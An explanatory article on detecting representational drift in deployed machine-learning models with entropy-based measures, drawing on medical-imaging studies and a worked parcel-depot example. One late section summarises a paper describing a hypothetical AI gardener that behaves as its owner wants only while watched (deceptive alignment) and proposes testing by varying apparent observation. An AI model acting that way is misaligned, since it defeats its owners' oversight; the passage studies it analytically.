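# Measuring representational drift in deployed machine-learning models with entropy

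## What is representational drift, and why measure it with entropy?

Representational drift is a change over time in the statistical relation between a machine-learning model's internal vectors and the facts they should represent. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays turns each image into a vector, a long list of numbers, before giving an answer. At release, some vectors are associated with pneumonia and others with healthy lungs. A year later, the same vectors may be associated with something else, or with nothing in particular, and the model's answers get worse without any error message. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, can quantify this loss as the uncertainty about the diagnosis that remains once the vector is known.

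### From a patient to a score

In the Swiss canton of St. Gallen, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one version of a commercial cancer-detection algorithm on 22,673 screening mammograms from three makes of machine. In this example, the environment state, S, is whether the woman has breast cancer, and the input, X, is the image the machine produces. A neural network typically computes from X a representation, Z, an internal vector also called an embedding or activation. A last stage turns Z into the output, here a score from 0 to 100, and the software flags every woman whose score reaches a threshold.

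S → X → Z → output

Suppose a clinic replaces its Siemens machine with a Philips one and doesn't change the software. With a single threshold of 23 for all machines, the algorithm in St. Gallen flagged 90.5% of the cancers imaged on Siemens machines and 65.7% of those imaged on Philips machines. The gap arose because the algorithm tended to give cancers lower scores on Philips machines. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the median score was 75 on Siemens machines and 28 on Philips.

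The study compared clinics and did not follow them before and after a change, and the Philips figure is based on 35 cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 81%. Still, a gap of about ten points in the average score remained after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and family history. The cancers were also visible in the images. Radiologists who read the Philips mammograms reached a sensitivity of 94.3%, though this overstates their performance, since most cancers entered the study because radiologists had found them. The loss therefore probably happened somewhere between X and the output. The study recorded scores but not internal vectors, so it can't show how much information Z had lost. Lowering the threshold to 16 for the Philips machines caught four of the twelve missed cancers, so some of the information had survived in the lower scores.

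### How a model that never changes can drift

The relation between S and Z can break because the world, the sensor or the input pipeline changes, or because somebody updates the model.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied how a change in the world, the arrival of COVID-19, affected a classifier of 14 chest conditions at an Ontario hospital system. They used 239,235 X-rays from before and after the disease arrived. A statistical test on the images and the model's outputs detected the change after a delay, but the usual performance measure, AUROC, stayed roughly level. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

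A sensor's output can change without new hardware. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, simulated a manufacturer's update that sharpened mammograms, and the balance between missed cancers and false alarms shifted immediately. Such differences are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that equipment settings varied and that machines of one make were running several software versions at the same time. The effect also depends on the model. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, a multi-centre study of breast-cancer diagnosis from ultrasound, some models handled new imaging software well enough and others generalised poorly. Outside medicine, the cause may be a simple data fault. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*,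 a survey of model monitoring, give the example of a website whose log format changes silently and corrupts the inputs of a model that predicts which customers will leave.

Updates to the model itself are routine too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that makers of approved mammography models regularly issue new versions. After an update, the same image may produce a different vector.

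A frozen encoder, a deployed model whose weights no longer change, rules out this last cause. It is a fixed function f, and the same X always gives the same Z. But the probability of seeing a code z in state s at time t is

P_t(z | s) = the sum of P_t(x | s) over all inputs x for which f(x) = z

and only f is fixed in that formula. If cancers start to produce different images, P_t(x | s) changes and cancers start to produce different codes.

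Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, show how large the effect can be. For each of 15 frozen image encoders, they trained a simple decoder, a small model that predicts S from Z, to classify five types of white blood cell from one public dataset. On held-out images from that dataset, the decoders had macro-F1 scores (an average over cell types in which 1 is perfect) of at least 0.98. On three other datasets the scores fell by 34 to 72%, although no weight had changed. With two of the encoders, the decoder correctly classified only 16 to 20% of lymphocytes and labelled others as neutrophils. The cause of the drop is hard to isolate because the datasets differ in scanner, laboratory and stain all at once.

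Neuroscientists use "representational drift" more narrowly. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a lasting change in how neurons respond to the same task while performance stays the same. If performance falls, the paper calls the change forgetting. In its formal definition, the connection weights change while the inputs stay fixed. A frozen encoder therefore cannot drift in this sense, and most of the failures described above would not count as drift.

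### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers sort changes in data by which probabilities move and which stay put.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes, but P(S | X), the probability of each state given the input, does not. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) discusses a model that outlines brain tumours as radiologists do. If developers train it mostly on older patients and a clinic uses it on younger ones, the brains look different, but a radiologist would still outline any given scan the same way.

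In **label shift**, the frequency of the states, P(S), changes, but the appearance of each state, P(X | S), does not. The standard example, which *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) also uses, is a pneumonia outbreak. Suppose a shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and in 10% of the others. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has about a 7% chance of having it. If an outbreak raises the rate to 10%, that chance rises to 47%, even though pneumonia looks the same as before.

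In **concept shift**, P(S | X) changes while P(X) does not, so the same input corresponds to a different state. For example, doctors might have labelled a hazy pattern in a chest X-ray as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and would label it as COVID-19 afterwards (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*).

The literature disagrees on how to classify the scanner replacement. Dombrowski and colleagues treat it as covariate shift, while Castro and colleagues give it a separate class, acquisition shift, in which the same anatomy yields a different image. The distinction matters because covariate shift assumes that a given image still indicates the same diagnosis. That assumption fails if healthy dense tissue on the new machine looks the way a tumour did on the old one.

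A pure covariate shift in X can also complicate the monitoring of Z. An encoder gives similar codes to many different images, so the shift can change what a code means. Suppose a code covers two sorts of image, one with cancer in 2% of cases and the other in 40%. When both sorts are equally common, the code means a 21% risk. If a new machine makes the second sort four times as common as the first, the code means a 32% risk, even though the risk for any given image has not changed. The terms "covariate", "label" and "concept" describe inputs and states, and none of them is enough on its own to determine what happened to the representation.

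### Entropy, in bits

The entropy of S is the average surprise at learning its value:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its result is mostly predictable. A fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once something else is known:

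H(S | Z) = −Σ p(s, z) log₂ p(s | z)

Let S be the roll of the die and let Z be a code that shows only whether the roll was odd or even. Three numbers remain possible, so H(S | Z) is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. This quantity is the state ambiguity of the code. Mutual information is the part of the uncertainty that the code removes:

I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

Here it is exactly 1 bit. Now let the camera above the die develop a fault, so that one code in ten comes out wrong. State ambiguity rises to 2.05 bits and mutual information falls to 0.53. The second half of the formula gives the same answer from the other side. H(Z | S), the within-state dispersion, was zero while each roll always produced the same code; with the fault it is 0.47 bits. (Real representations are vectors of continuous numbers, for which entropy takes more care to define.)

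We can use these quantities to measure a shift as well as name it. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) measures concept shift as I(S; T | X), where T marks whether an example comes from the training data or the test data. This is the number of bits T adds about the state S when the input X is already known. If it is above zero, any sufficiently flexible model that fits the training data must make errors on the test data.

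Relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution P lies from another distribution Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s) / q(s)]

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each outcome when the code assumes distribution Q but the true distribution is P. If the code assumes a 90% probability of heads and the coin is fair, each toss takes an average of 0.74 bits on top of the unavoidable 1 bit. If the code assumes a fair coin and heads comes up 90% of the time, the excess is 0.53 bits, so the divergence depends on which distribution is the true one.

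The same sum applies to a decoder. Its log loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true state, which equals the state ambiguity H(S | Z) plus the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the decoder's. Sharma and Tapadiva report that the log loss of their blood-cell decoders rose from 0.03 on the original dataset to an average of 3.2 on the others. These figures are presumably in nats, which are based on natural logarithms, so 3.2 is about 4.6 bits. With five cell types, the state ambiguity can be at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so at least about half of the loss must come from decoder mismatch. The relationship between codes and cell types had changed, but the decoders still assigned high probabilities based on the old one. The log loss alone doesn't show how much information about cell type the codes had lost.

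### What entropy might add to accuracy

Accuracy is simpler to compute and to explain, so entropy has to earn its place.

One argument for entropy is that bits are a common unit, so a hospital could in principle put a blood-cell classifier and a tumour locator on the same scale. But the state ambiguity, H(S | Z), can change even when the scanner and the model are working properly. If the shadow is the code, the pneumonia outbreak raises it from 0.06 to 0.31 bits, because there is more uncertainty about patients' state when more of them are ill. A figure for H(S | Z) therefore means little unless H(S) is reported with it.

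Another argument for measuring entropy is that it can give early warning. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and an encoder separates a tenth of patients, whose risk is 32%, from the rest, whose risk is 2%. The most probable answer is "healthy" for everyone, and it is right 95% of the time. If the encoder then loses all ability to tell the groups apart, the accuracy of that answer stays at 95%, but the state ambiguity rises from 0.22 to 0.29 bits. Experiments give some support for looking at vectors before decisions. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared monitors on mammograms in which the mix of scanners changed. With 250 examinations, a test on the model's outputs detected 25% of the changes, and tests on internal features detected at least 80%, except for those that used a randomly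 initialised network. None of these tests measures entropy, however. Kore and colleagues also found that the Brier score, which like log loss evaluates probabilities rather than decisions, was less sensitive to artificial shifts than tests on the data were.

Entropy also needs no decision threshold, which is only partly an advantage. AUROC needs no threshold either, and in the 2023 experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues, the models' AUROC held steady on new scanners while the balance of missed cancers and false alarms shifted substantially. Patients' results depend on the threshold the clinic uses, so such a shift can harm them. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible relabelling of the codes, so it could miss this kind of harm just as AUROC did.

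This insensitivity can be useful. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) shifted the internal vectors of two chest X-ray classifiers in a direction that does not affect the final layer's output. All 18 outputs stayed the same to within 10⁻¹³, yet a monitor that compared the vectors with earlier ones raised an alarm in all six trials. By definition, adding a constant to every vector does not change H(S | Z), so a monitor of state ambiguity should not have raised an alarm, though Badea and colleagues did not test one. A clinic would need to know its patients' true state to run such a monitor, and in breast screening, biopsy results are not available when the software reads the image.

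## Which entropy should be tracked?

The operator of a deployed model could track any of five quantities over time: the total entropy of the codes, H(Z); the within-state dispersion, H(Z | S); the state ambiguity, H(S | Z); the mutual information, I(S; Z); or the relative entropy between today's codes and those in the reference window, a stretch of data from around release. All but the first and last require the true states as well as the codes. Suppose for now that someone records the true state of every case and that there are enough cases to determine the probabilities exactly.

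### One encoder and five changes

A depot sorts equal numbers of parcels for four regions (north, south, east and west). Each parcel carries a sticker in its region's colour. A camera photographs the parcel, and a frozen encoder turns the photograph into one of four codes, one for each colour. The region is the state S and the code is Z.

Nine times in ten, the encoder produces the code that matches the region. The errors fall evenly on the other three codes, each with a probability of 1/30, so

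H(Z | S) = 0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂ 30 = 0.14 + 0.49 = 0.63 bits

All regions and all codes are equally common, so H(S | Z) is also 0.63 bits. Without the code, the uncertainty about the region is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, so the mutual information is 1.37 bits. A decoder fitted at release turns each code into a probability for each region, and the depot sends the parcel to the most probable region.

Now consider five things that might happen at the depot, one at a time:

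- Dust settles on the lens, and the right code appears only 70% of the time.
- The depot runs out of east stickers and puts west stickers on eastbound parcels.
- The depot exchanges the colours of north and south.
- A sale sends 70% of the parcels north and 10% to each of the other regions.
- A lamp starts to flicker. Half of the photographs come out dim, and each code now has a bright and a dim version.

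The first three changes send more parcels to the wrong region. If the decoder treats the dim version of a code like the bright one, the last two are harmless and its accuracy stays at 90%. All figures in the table are in bits.

| | At release | Dust | Shared sticker | Swapped stickers | Sale | Flickering lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy of the codes | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.68 | 2.00 | 1.51 | 3.00 |
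| Within-state dispersion | 0.63 | 1.36 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.63 |
| State ambiguity | 0.63 | 1.36 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Mutual information | 1.37 | 0.64 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 0.89 | 1.37 |
| Relative entropy, today's codes to release | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.49 | infinite |

### What the codes show on their own

A rise in H(Z) means that the codes have become more varied. In the depot, it rises only for the lamp, which does no harm. It doesn't change for the dust because H(Z) is the sum of I(S; Z) and H(Z | S), and dust lowers the first by 0.73 bits and raises the second by the same amount, leaving the total at 2 bits. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) proves a general form of this split for any encoder whose codes depend on the state only through the input, and concludes that a single total cannot distinguish the two parts. *An Ensemble Classification Algorithm Based on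 Information Entropy for Data Streams* (2017) uses plain entropy as an alarm, flagging drift when the entropies of two neighbouring blocks of data differ by more than a statistical bound allows. Applied to the depot's codes, the same rule would raise an alarm for the lamp but not for the dust or the swapped stickers.

Relative entropy compares the two distributions code by code, so it picks up some changes that H(Z) misses. If the sale moved from north to south, H(Z) would stay at 1.51 bits, but the relative entropy between the two weeks would be 1.26 bits. A rise in relative entropy means that the encoder is producing different codes from before, or the same ones in different proportions. Even a trivial change can make it very large. The lamp makes it infinite because the dim codes never occurred at release, though practical estimators smooth the probabilities and return a large number instead.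 Relative entropy is zero for both the dust and the swap, since each code still appears a quarter of the time. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) make the general point in *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* that a detector without labels can find changes in the distribution of the inputs but not in the relation of labels to inputs.

Shikhman (2026), in *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, tested relative entropy as a trigger for retraining. The experiments measured the relative entropy of a logistic regression classifier's input features, X, not of a network's codes. The program retrained the classifier and reset the reference whenever the estimate rose more than two standard deviations above its running average. On daily page views of Wikipedia's Bitcoin article, this classifier's average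 log loss was 0.638, against 0.646 for one retrained at every step, and it was retrained 2.7% as often. On synthetic data, the losses were 0.561 with the trigger and 0.559 with retraining at every step.

The results on the other two datasets are less encouraging. For the direction of the US stock market, the losses were 0.702 and 0.698. Shikhman counts this as a success, but forecasting 50% every day gives a log loss of 0.693 (in nats), so neither classifier had any skill that drift could reduce. On heartbeat recordings the trigger failed, with a loss of 0.322 against 0.129. Shikhman's explanation is that the appearance of normal and abnormal beats changed, while differences between patients and recording conditions dominated the estimate. In the terms used here, harmless variation hid a change in P(X | S) that mattered.

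The mix of states can be inferred from the codes only if each state keeps producing the same codes as before. After the depot starts to share stickers, the old probabilities would imply that half of all parcels were going west and none were going east. *Learning to Test* (2026) uses the distribution of codes to infer how often a system violates a stability condition, and it bounds the error that such changes can cause. If the codes of a class drift by a distance δ, the inferred share of violations is off by at most δ divided by the distance between the two classes' codes. With classes 0.8 apart, a drift of 0.08 could shift the estimate by up to 10 percentage points. Some drift of this kind seems hard to avoid, because with the paper's trained encoder the codes of each class moved slightly even under benign shifts.

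### Dispersion, ambiguity and mutual information

A rise in the within-state dispersion, H(Z | S), means that parcels for the same region now produce more varied codes. Dust raises it, but the flickering lamp raises it more, from 0.63 to 1.63 bits, without causing any extra errors.

Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020), in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, show where the problem comes from. They split the dispersion into two parts:

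H(Z | S) = I(X; Z | S) + H(Z | X)

The second part is randomness inside the encoder, and a frozen encoder has none. All of its dispersion is therefore I(X; Z | S), the information that the code carries about the photograph beyond what the region explains. *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (2020) calls this "superfluous information". It includes brightness, as well as the shadows, backgrounds and camera angles that a real image encoder records.

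The shared sticker also leaves dispersion unchanged. Eastbound parcels now produce the same codes as westbound parcels, with the same spread, so H(Z | S) stays at 0.63 bits even though the codes no longer distinguish the two regions. A fall in dispersion doesn't necessarily mean the encoder has improved. If the camera froze on one picture, every parcel would get the same code and dispersion would be zero, as it would be for a perfect encoder.

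Researchers who study training often use geometric measures related to dispersion. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) describes several, including the ratio of the variation within classes to the variation between them. This ratio rises when two classes move closer together, because the variation between them shrinks. The paper also cites Kornblith and colleagues, who found that the features of networks with tighter classes tended to work less well on new tasks. Low dispersion may therefore make a model's features less useful for new tasks, even when the model has not drifted.

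No published work appears to propose tracking H(Z | S) in a deployed model. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) puts it into a training objective, as Kirsch and colleagues do, so that the network learns to discard irrelevant detail. The closest work to tracking it is in neuroscience. *Representational drift changes the encoding of fast and slow-varying natural scene features* (2023) groups samples of neural activity by their moment in a scene and finds that drift increases the average distance between samples in the same group. Drift also changes the angles between groups, so the spread within groups is only part of what changes. Among monitors meant for deployment, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) combines the distance between recent and reference embeddings with the average predictive entropy (the entropy of the model's output probabilities) and, once late labels arrive, a calibration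 check. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) tracks the geometry of the representations, on the grounds that monitoring after deployment needs a measure that doesn't require labels.

State ambiguity, H(S | Z), is closer to what the depot cares about. It measures how much doubt the code leaves about the region. It rises for the dust and the shared sticker but does not change for the lamp. As long as the mix of states stays the same, mutual information falls by as much as state ambiguity rises.

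When the mix changes, as it did in the pneumonia outbreak, ambiguity and mutual information can support opposite conclusions. During the sale, ambiguity falls from 0.63 to 0.47 bits, which looks like an improvement, while mutual information falls from 1.37 to 0.89, which looks like damage, although the encoder is working as before. When the sale ends, ambiguity returns to 0.63, and a monitor could wrongly flag this as drift. The depot can remove the effect by weighting its parcels so that each region again makes up a quarter of the total. Both figures then return to their release values, because the codes within each region have not changed.

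All three conditional measures also depend on the choice of S. *Interpreting Manifolds and Graph Neural Embeddings from Internet of Things Traffic Flows* (2026) tested a classifier of network attacks on three successive stretches of traffic. Its score on the two-way task rose from 0.773 to 0.908, while its score for one type of attack, reconnaissance, fell from 0.458 to 0.093. In the representation, the cluster for Mirai, a type of malware, moved to overlap the cluster for denial-of-service attacks, much as east moved onto west in the depot. Such a merger should raise the ambiguity if S is the type of attack, but can leave it unchanged or even lower it if S has only two values.

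Drift in brains also depends on which variable is decoded. In *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex*, classifiers trained on the activity of mouse neurons could still identify the animal's surroundings above chance on the fifth day, but their accuracy for its choice of movement was close to chance by the third.

### When two codes swap meaning

After the depot exchanges the colours of north and south, every number in the table is the same as at release, because entropy depends on the probabilities and not on which outcome each one belongs to. The code that used to mean north now means south 90% of the time, but the old decoder still sends those parcels north. It routes 90% of the parcels bound for east and west correctly, but only one in thirty of those bound for north and south, so its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 47%.

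Conditional entropy alone can detect blurring, where codes become less informative, but not consistent relabelling, where they become informative about something else.

Exact swaps may be rare in practice, but partial ones are easy to find. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, 2019) tested models that predict in-hospital deaths, using records from later years than their training data. After a system-wide change in record-keeping in 2008, the AUROC of one model fell by 0.29. When the researchers first grouped the raw entries by clinical meaning, it fell by only 0.06. Most of the useful information had evidently survived the change, but in entries that a model trained on the old records could not use. The relabelling was in the inputs, though, and Nestor did not examine internal vectors.

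Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, measured something similar in the brains of mice running through a virtual maze. A linear decoder fitted to a single day's neural activity could locate the animal to within 47 cm on average, compared with about 1.5 m for guessing. The further a day was from the one it was fitted to, the worse this decoder did. Decoders refitted each day kept working, so the information was still there. The change was also only partial. One decoder fitted to several days together did only slightly worse than the daily ones, and weight changes of roughly 12 to 25% per session were enough to close most of the gap.

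In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), the codes are English captions. A speaker program picked fluent and accurate captions for a target image, and a listener program trained alongside it used them to find the right image more often than human listeners did. This suggests that the two programs had developed their own interpretation of the captions. The paper measures this "pragmatic drift" as the difference between the success rates of the trained listener and the human listeners. The trained listener corresponds to a decoder refitted on current data, and the humans to a fixed decoder.

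A swap briefly changes the entropies if the data window straddles it. Suppose the depot exchanges the stickers halfway through a week. Over that whole week, the north code means north half the time and south half the time, and the state ambiguity is 0.99 bits. The following week it is back at 0.63. Gower-Winter and Krempl give the general rule that, for a fixed distribution of inputs, the mutual information in pooled data cannot exceed the average of the separate periods. It therefore falls when the periods disagree, even if each is perfectly orderly. Their decision-tree method uses this effect. Where arrival time separates the labels better than any input feature does, the method discards older examples whose labels conflict with recent ones.

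The excess in the pooled week, 0.36 bits, measures relabelling. It equals I(S; T | Z), where T marks whether a parcel came before or after the change. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* calls this quantity latent concept shift. Other measures also compare distributions instead of their entropies. *Measuring the Discrepancy between Conditional Distributions* (2020) tests whether the probabilities of the labels given the inputs differ between two neighbouring windows. *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) separately measures how much the distribution of inputs has changed within each class and how much the distribution of classes has changed for each input. Both papers use raw inputs, but the same comparisons would reveal the swap if codes replaced the inputs.

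### The loss of a frozen decoder

There is a simpler way to catch a swap, which is to keep the old decoder and measure its log loss on current data. As with the blood-cell decoders, this frozen-decoder loss is the sum of state ambiguity and decoder mismatch, and the derivation is short. Let q(s | z) be the probability that the decoder gives to region s after code z, and let p stand for the current true probabilities. Then

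L = −Σ p(s, z) log₂ q(s | z)

Since −log₂ q = −log₂ p + log₂(p/q), the sum splits in two:

L = −Σ p(s, z) log₂ p(s | z) + Σ p(s, z) log₂ [p(s | z) / q(s | z)]

The second sum is a relative entropy, averaged over the codes as they now occur:

L = H(S | Z) + Σ p(z) D( p(S | z) ‖ q(S | z) )

The mismatch is never negative. Kirsch and colleagues prove the same identity for a decoder in training, where the mismatch shrinks as the decoder learns. After deployment, the mismatch can grow again because the world changes while the decoder stays fixed.

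For the swap, take the code that used to mean north. The decoder gives north 0.9 and south 1/30, and the true figures are now the other way round. The relative entropy at this code is

(0.9 − 1/30) × log₂ 27 = 4.12 bits

The value is the same for the south code and zero for the other two. Half of all parcels carry one of the swapped codes, so the average is 2.06 bits. Adding the unchanged ambiguity of 0.63 bits gives a frozen-decoder loss of 2.69 bits. The next table shows the same calculation for every change at the depot.

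| | Old decoder's accuracy | Frozen-decoder loss | State ambiguity | Decoder mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 90% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Dust | 70% | 1.58 | 1.36 | 0.22 |
| Shared sticker | 68% | 1.66 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Swapped stickers | 47% | 2.69 | 0.63 | 2.06 |
| Sale | 90% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Flickering lamp | 90% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |

Refitting the decoder would remove the mismatch but not the ambiguity. After the swap, it would restore accuracy to 90%. After the dust, accuracy would stay at 70%, and the only gain would be better calibrated probabilities, since the old decoder still gives 90% to answers that are right 70% of the time. With the shared sticker, refitting would cut the loss from 1.66 to 0.95 bits but sort no more parcels correctly, because the codes no longer distinguish east from west.

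Ambiguity has two sources of its own, which *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* also keeps apart. For a frozen encoder,

H(S | Z) = H(S | X) + I(S; X | Z)

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even after a perfect reading of the photograph, and the second is the uncertainty added when the encoder discards information. If the dust is too thick for anyone to read the sticker, the depot needs to clean the lens, but if a person can still read it easily, a better encoder would help. The radiologists in St. Gallen found most of the cancers on the Philips mammograms, which shows that the first term was small there.

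Mismatch can rise even when no codes have swapped. During the sale it rises from zero to 0.16 bits because the decoder's probabilities are still based on four equally common regions. Ambiguity falls by the same amount, so the total loss does not change. Some of a decoder's loss comes from an imperfect fit even on the day of release, so the useful figure is the increase in mismatch since then.

Bits of mismatch are also a poor guide to the number of errors. If the encoder had been right 99% of the time at release, the same swap would reduce accuracy to about 50%, close to the 47% in the example, but the mismatch would be 4.05 bits instead of 2.06, because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Kirsch and colleagues show that a decoder that samples its answers from its own probabilities, with a loss of L bits, is wrong at most 1 − 2^(−L) of the time. In the example, this limit is 35%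 at release and 84% after the swap, which is too loose to replace counting errors.

The choice of decoder to freeze also matters. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* notes that a decoder fitted to one day's brain activity fails over the following days while the animal's behaviour stays the same, and offers a model in which the brain's own readout is unaffected. A separate probe could mislead an engineer in the same way, by failing while the model's outputs are unaffected. To detect harm, the decoder to freeze and score is the model's actual output layer.

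### Systems with memory and goals

*The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) defines representation as the information that a system's internal states share with the environment beyond what its sensors currently show, or I(S; Z | X) in the notation used here. The depot's encoder is frozen and has no memory, so it computes each code from the current photograph alone, and this quantity is always zero. Under the paper's definition, such a code would not count as a representation. The paper compares it to the inside of a digital camera, which only stores what comes through the lens. I(S; Z | X) therefore cannot serve as a sixth candidate.

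It does work for systems with memory. Marstaller and colleagues evolved simulated agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, using four sensors with a blind spot in the middle. Over thousands of generations, representation in this sense increased. They could track it because they had built the agents' world and could describe its state in four bits, including whether a block was large and which way it was moving.

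Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, extends this kind of analysis from facts to goals. The paper describes two AI gardeners whose owners want native plants in a natural style. The first has acquired a different idea of beauty and plants imported tulips in hexagons, openly and at all times. The second plants native flowers while its owner is watching and replaces them with grass, which takes less work, once the owner has gone. Young calls the first failure goal drift and the second deceptive alignment, and places them at different interfaces. Let G be the goal that the owner intends, A the system's actual goal and B its behaviour, and let O be 1 when somebody is observing and 0 otherwise. In goal drift, information goes missing between G and A:

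I(G; A) ≪ H(G)

In deception, it goes missing between A and B, but only under observation:

I(A; B | O = 1) ≪ I(A; B | O = 0)

The formulas show precisely why occasional inspections may not distinguish the two failures. An inspection reveals only how the system behaves when observed, and that can look the same in both cases. The formulas also imply a test, which is to vary whether the system appears to be observed and check whether its behaviour changes.

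Young does not measure any of this in a deployed system. The paper proposes an experiment in a simple grid world, where an agent would earn more for collecting "secret" items when it was not being evaluated, but it reports no results. Young acknowledges that nobody can directly read a large language model's goals and that estimating these quantities in live systems is still a substantial challenge. Young also acknowledges that the framework is static, while goals may drift over time.

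The formulas also inherit the weakness of mutual information. As with the swapped stickers, a system that always pursued the exact opposite of what its owner wanted would have I(G; A) equal to H(G), its maximum, and would pass as free of goal drift. And if the intended goal never varies, H(G) and I(G; A) are both zero, whatever the system does. The grid-world experiment would have this problem because its intended goal is always to collect the same type of item. Getting a meaningful number would require training many agents with different intended goals and comparing them. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* takes a more practical approach to long conversations with language models. Its Intent Drift Score combines semantic, structural and temporal signals into one number that a program can compute during the conversation, without first establishing the model's goal.

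## Why is the entropy of a network's internal vectors hard to define?

The parcel depot's encoder had only four codes, so anyone could find their probabilities by counting. A real encoder turns each input into a vector of perhaps 4,096 numbers. Two different X-rays almost never produce the same vector, so almost every vector occurs only once and counting no longer works. The usual substitute, differential entropy, can change when nothing of interest has changed, and the information a vector carries about its input becomes infinite.

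### Differential entropy

Let Z be a single number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If we sort it into bins of width 1/8, its entropy is 3 bits, and with bins of width 1/16 it is 4 bits. Each halving of the width adds another bit, so the entropy of the exact value is infinite. Differential entropy, h, is what remains after subtracting the part that comes from the bins. For a probability density p(z) and narrow bins of width Δ,

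h(Z) = −∫ p(z) log₂ p(z) dz

H(binned Z) ≈ h(Z) − log₂ Δ

If Z is spread evenly over an interval of width w, its differential entropy h(Z) is log₂ w bits. That is 3 bits for a width of 8, zero for a width of 1 and −1 bit for a width of 1/2. A negative value only means that Z is more concentrated than an even spread over one unit, so the entropy depends on the choice of unit. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

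Vectors make this worse. Multiplying all d numbers in a vector by a spreads the same probability over |a|^d times the volume, so

h(aZ) = h(Z) + d log₂|a|

For a vector of 4,096 numbers, a 1% increase in scale adds 4,096 × log₂ 1.01, or about 59 bits, to the differential entropy. Slightly brighter images might cause this without changing any diagnosis. By comparison, uncertainty about which of five types a blood cell belongs to is at most 2.3 bits. The same formula holds within each state, so the within-state dispersion also rises by 59 bits.

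Some vectors have no density. For example, one network in the dispute described below reads handwritten digits by feeding 784 pixel values into a layer of 1,024 neurons. The layer's vectors lie on a surface of at most 784 dimensions, which has no volume in a 1,024-dimensional space. They therefore have no density there, and their differential entropy is minus infinity by convention.

Mutual information doesn't have the scale problem. It is the difference h(Z) − h(Z | S), so the 59 bits appear in both terms and cancel. More generally, it is the average of log₂[p(z | s) / p(z)], and any smooth, reversible change to Z multiplies both densities by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) point out in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that this invariance has a serious drawback. Randomly shuffling the inputs doesn't change the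 mutual information, so the measure can't distinguish a simple rule from an extremely complicated one.

### How much a vector reveals about its input

The within-state dispersion of a frozen encoder equals I(X; Z | S), and with continuous vectors this quantity breaks down. Once X is known, Z is a single point, and a distribution of zero width has a differential entropy of minus infinity. It follows that

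I(X; Z) = h(Z) − h(Z | X) = ∞

*Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) gives this short proof. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, present a more general theorem that also covers vectors without a density. If the inputs vary continuously, the information is infinite for almost every choice of weights, as long as the activation function (the function that each neuron applies to its total input) meets certain conditions, which the S-shaped function tanh does. Because a real number has endless digits, such a network can preserve every detail of its input in very small variations of its output.

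A computer can store only finitely many different images, and *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) assumes this to keep the information finite. But the information then tends to be a constant set by the number of images. If a dataset contains n different images, all equally likely, and each produces a different vector, then I(X; Z) is log₂ n. Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 different X-rays of pneumonia in one month and 1,000 in another. In both months the exact vectors have a within-state dispersion of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, whatever happened to the scanner in between, because the figure depends only on the number of X-rays.

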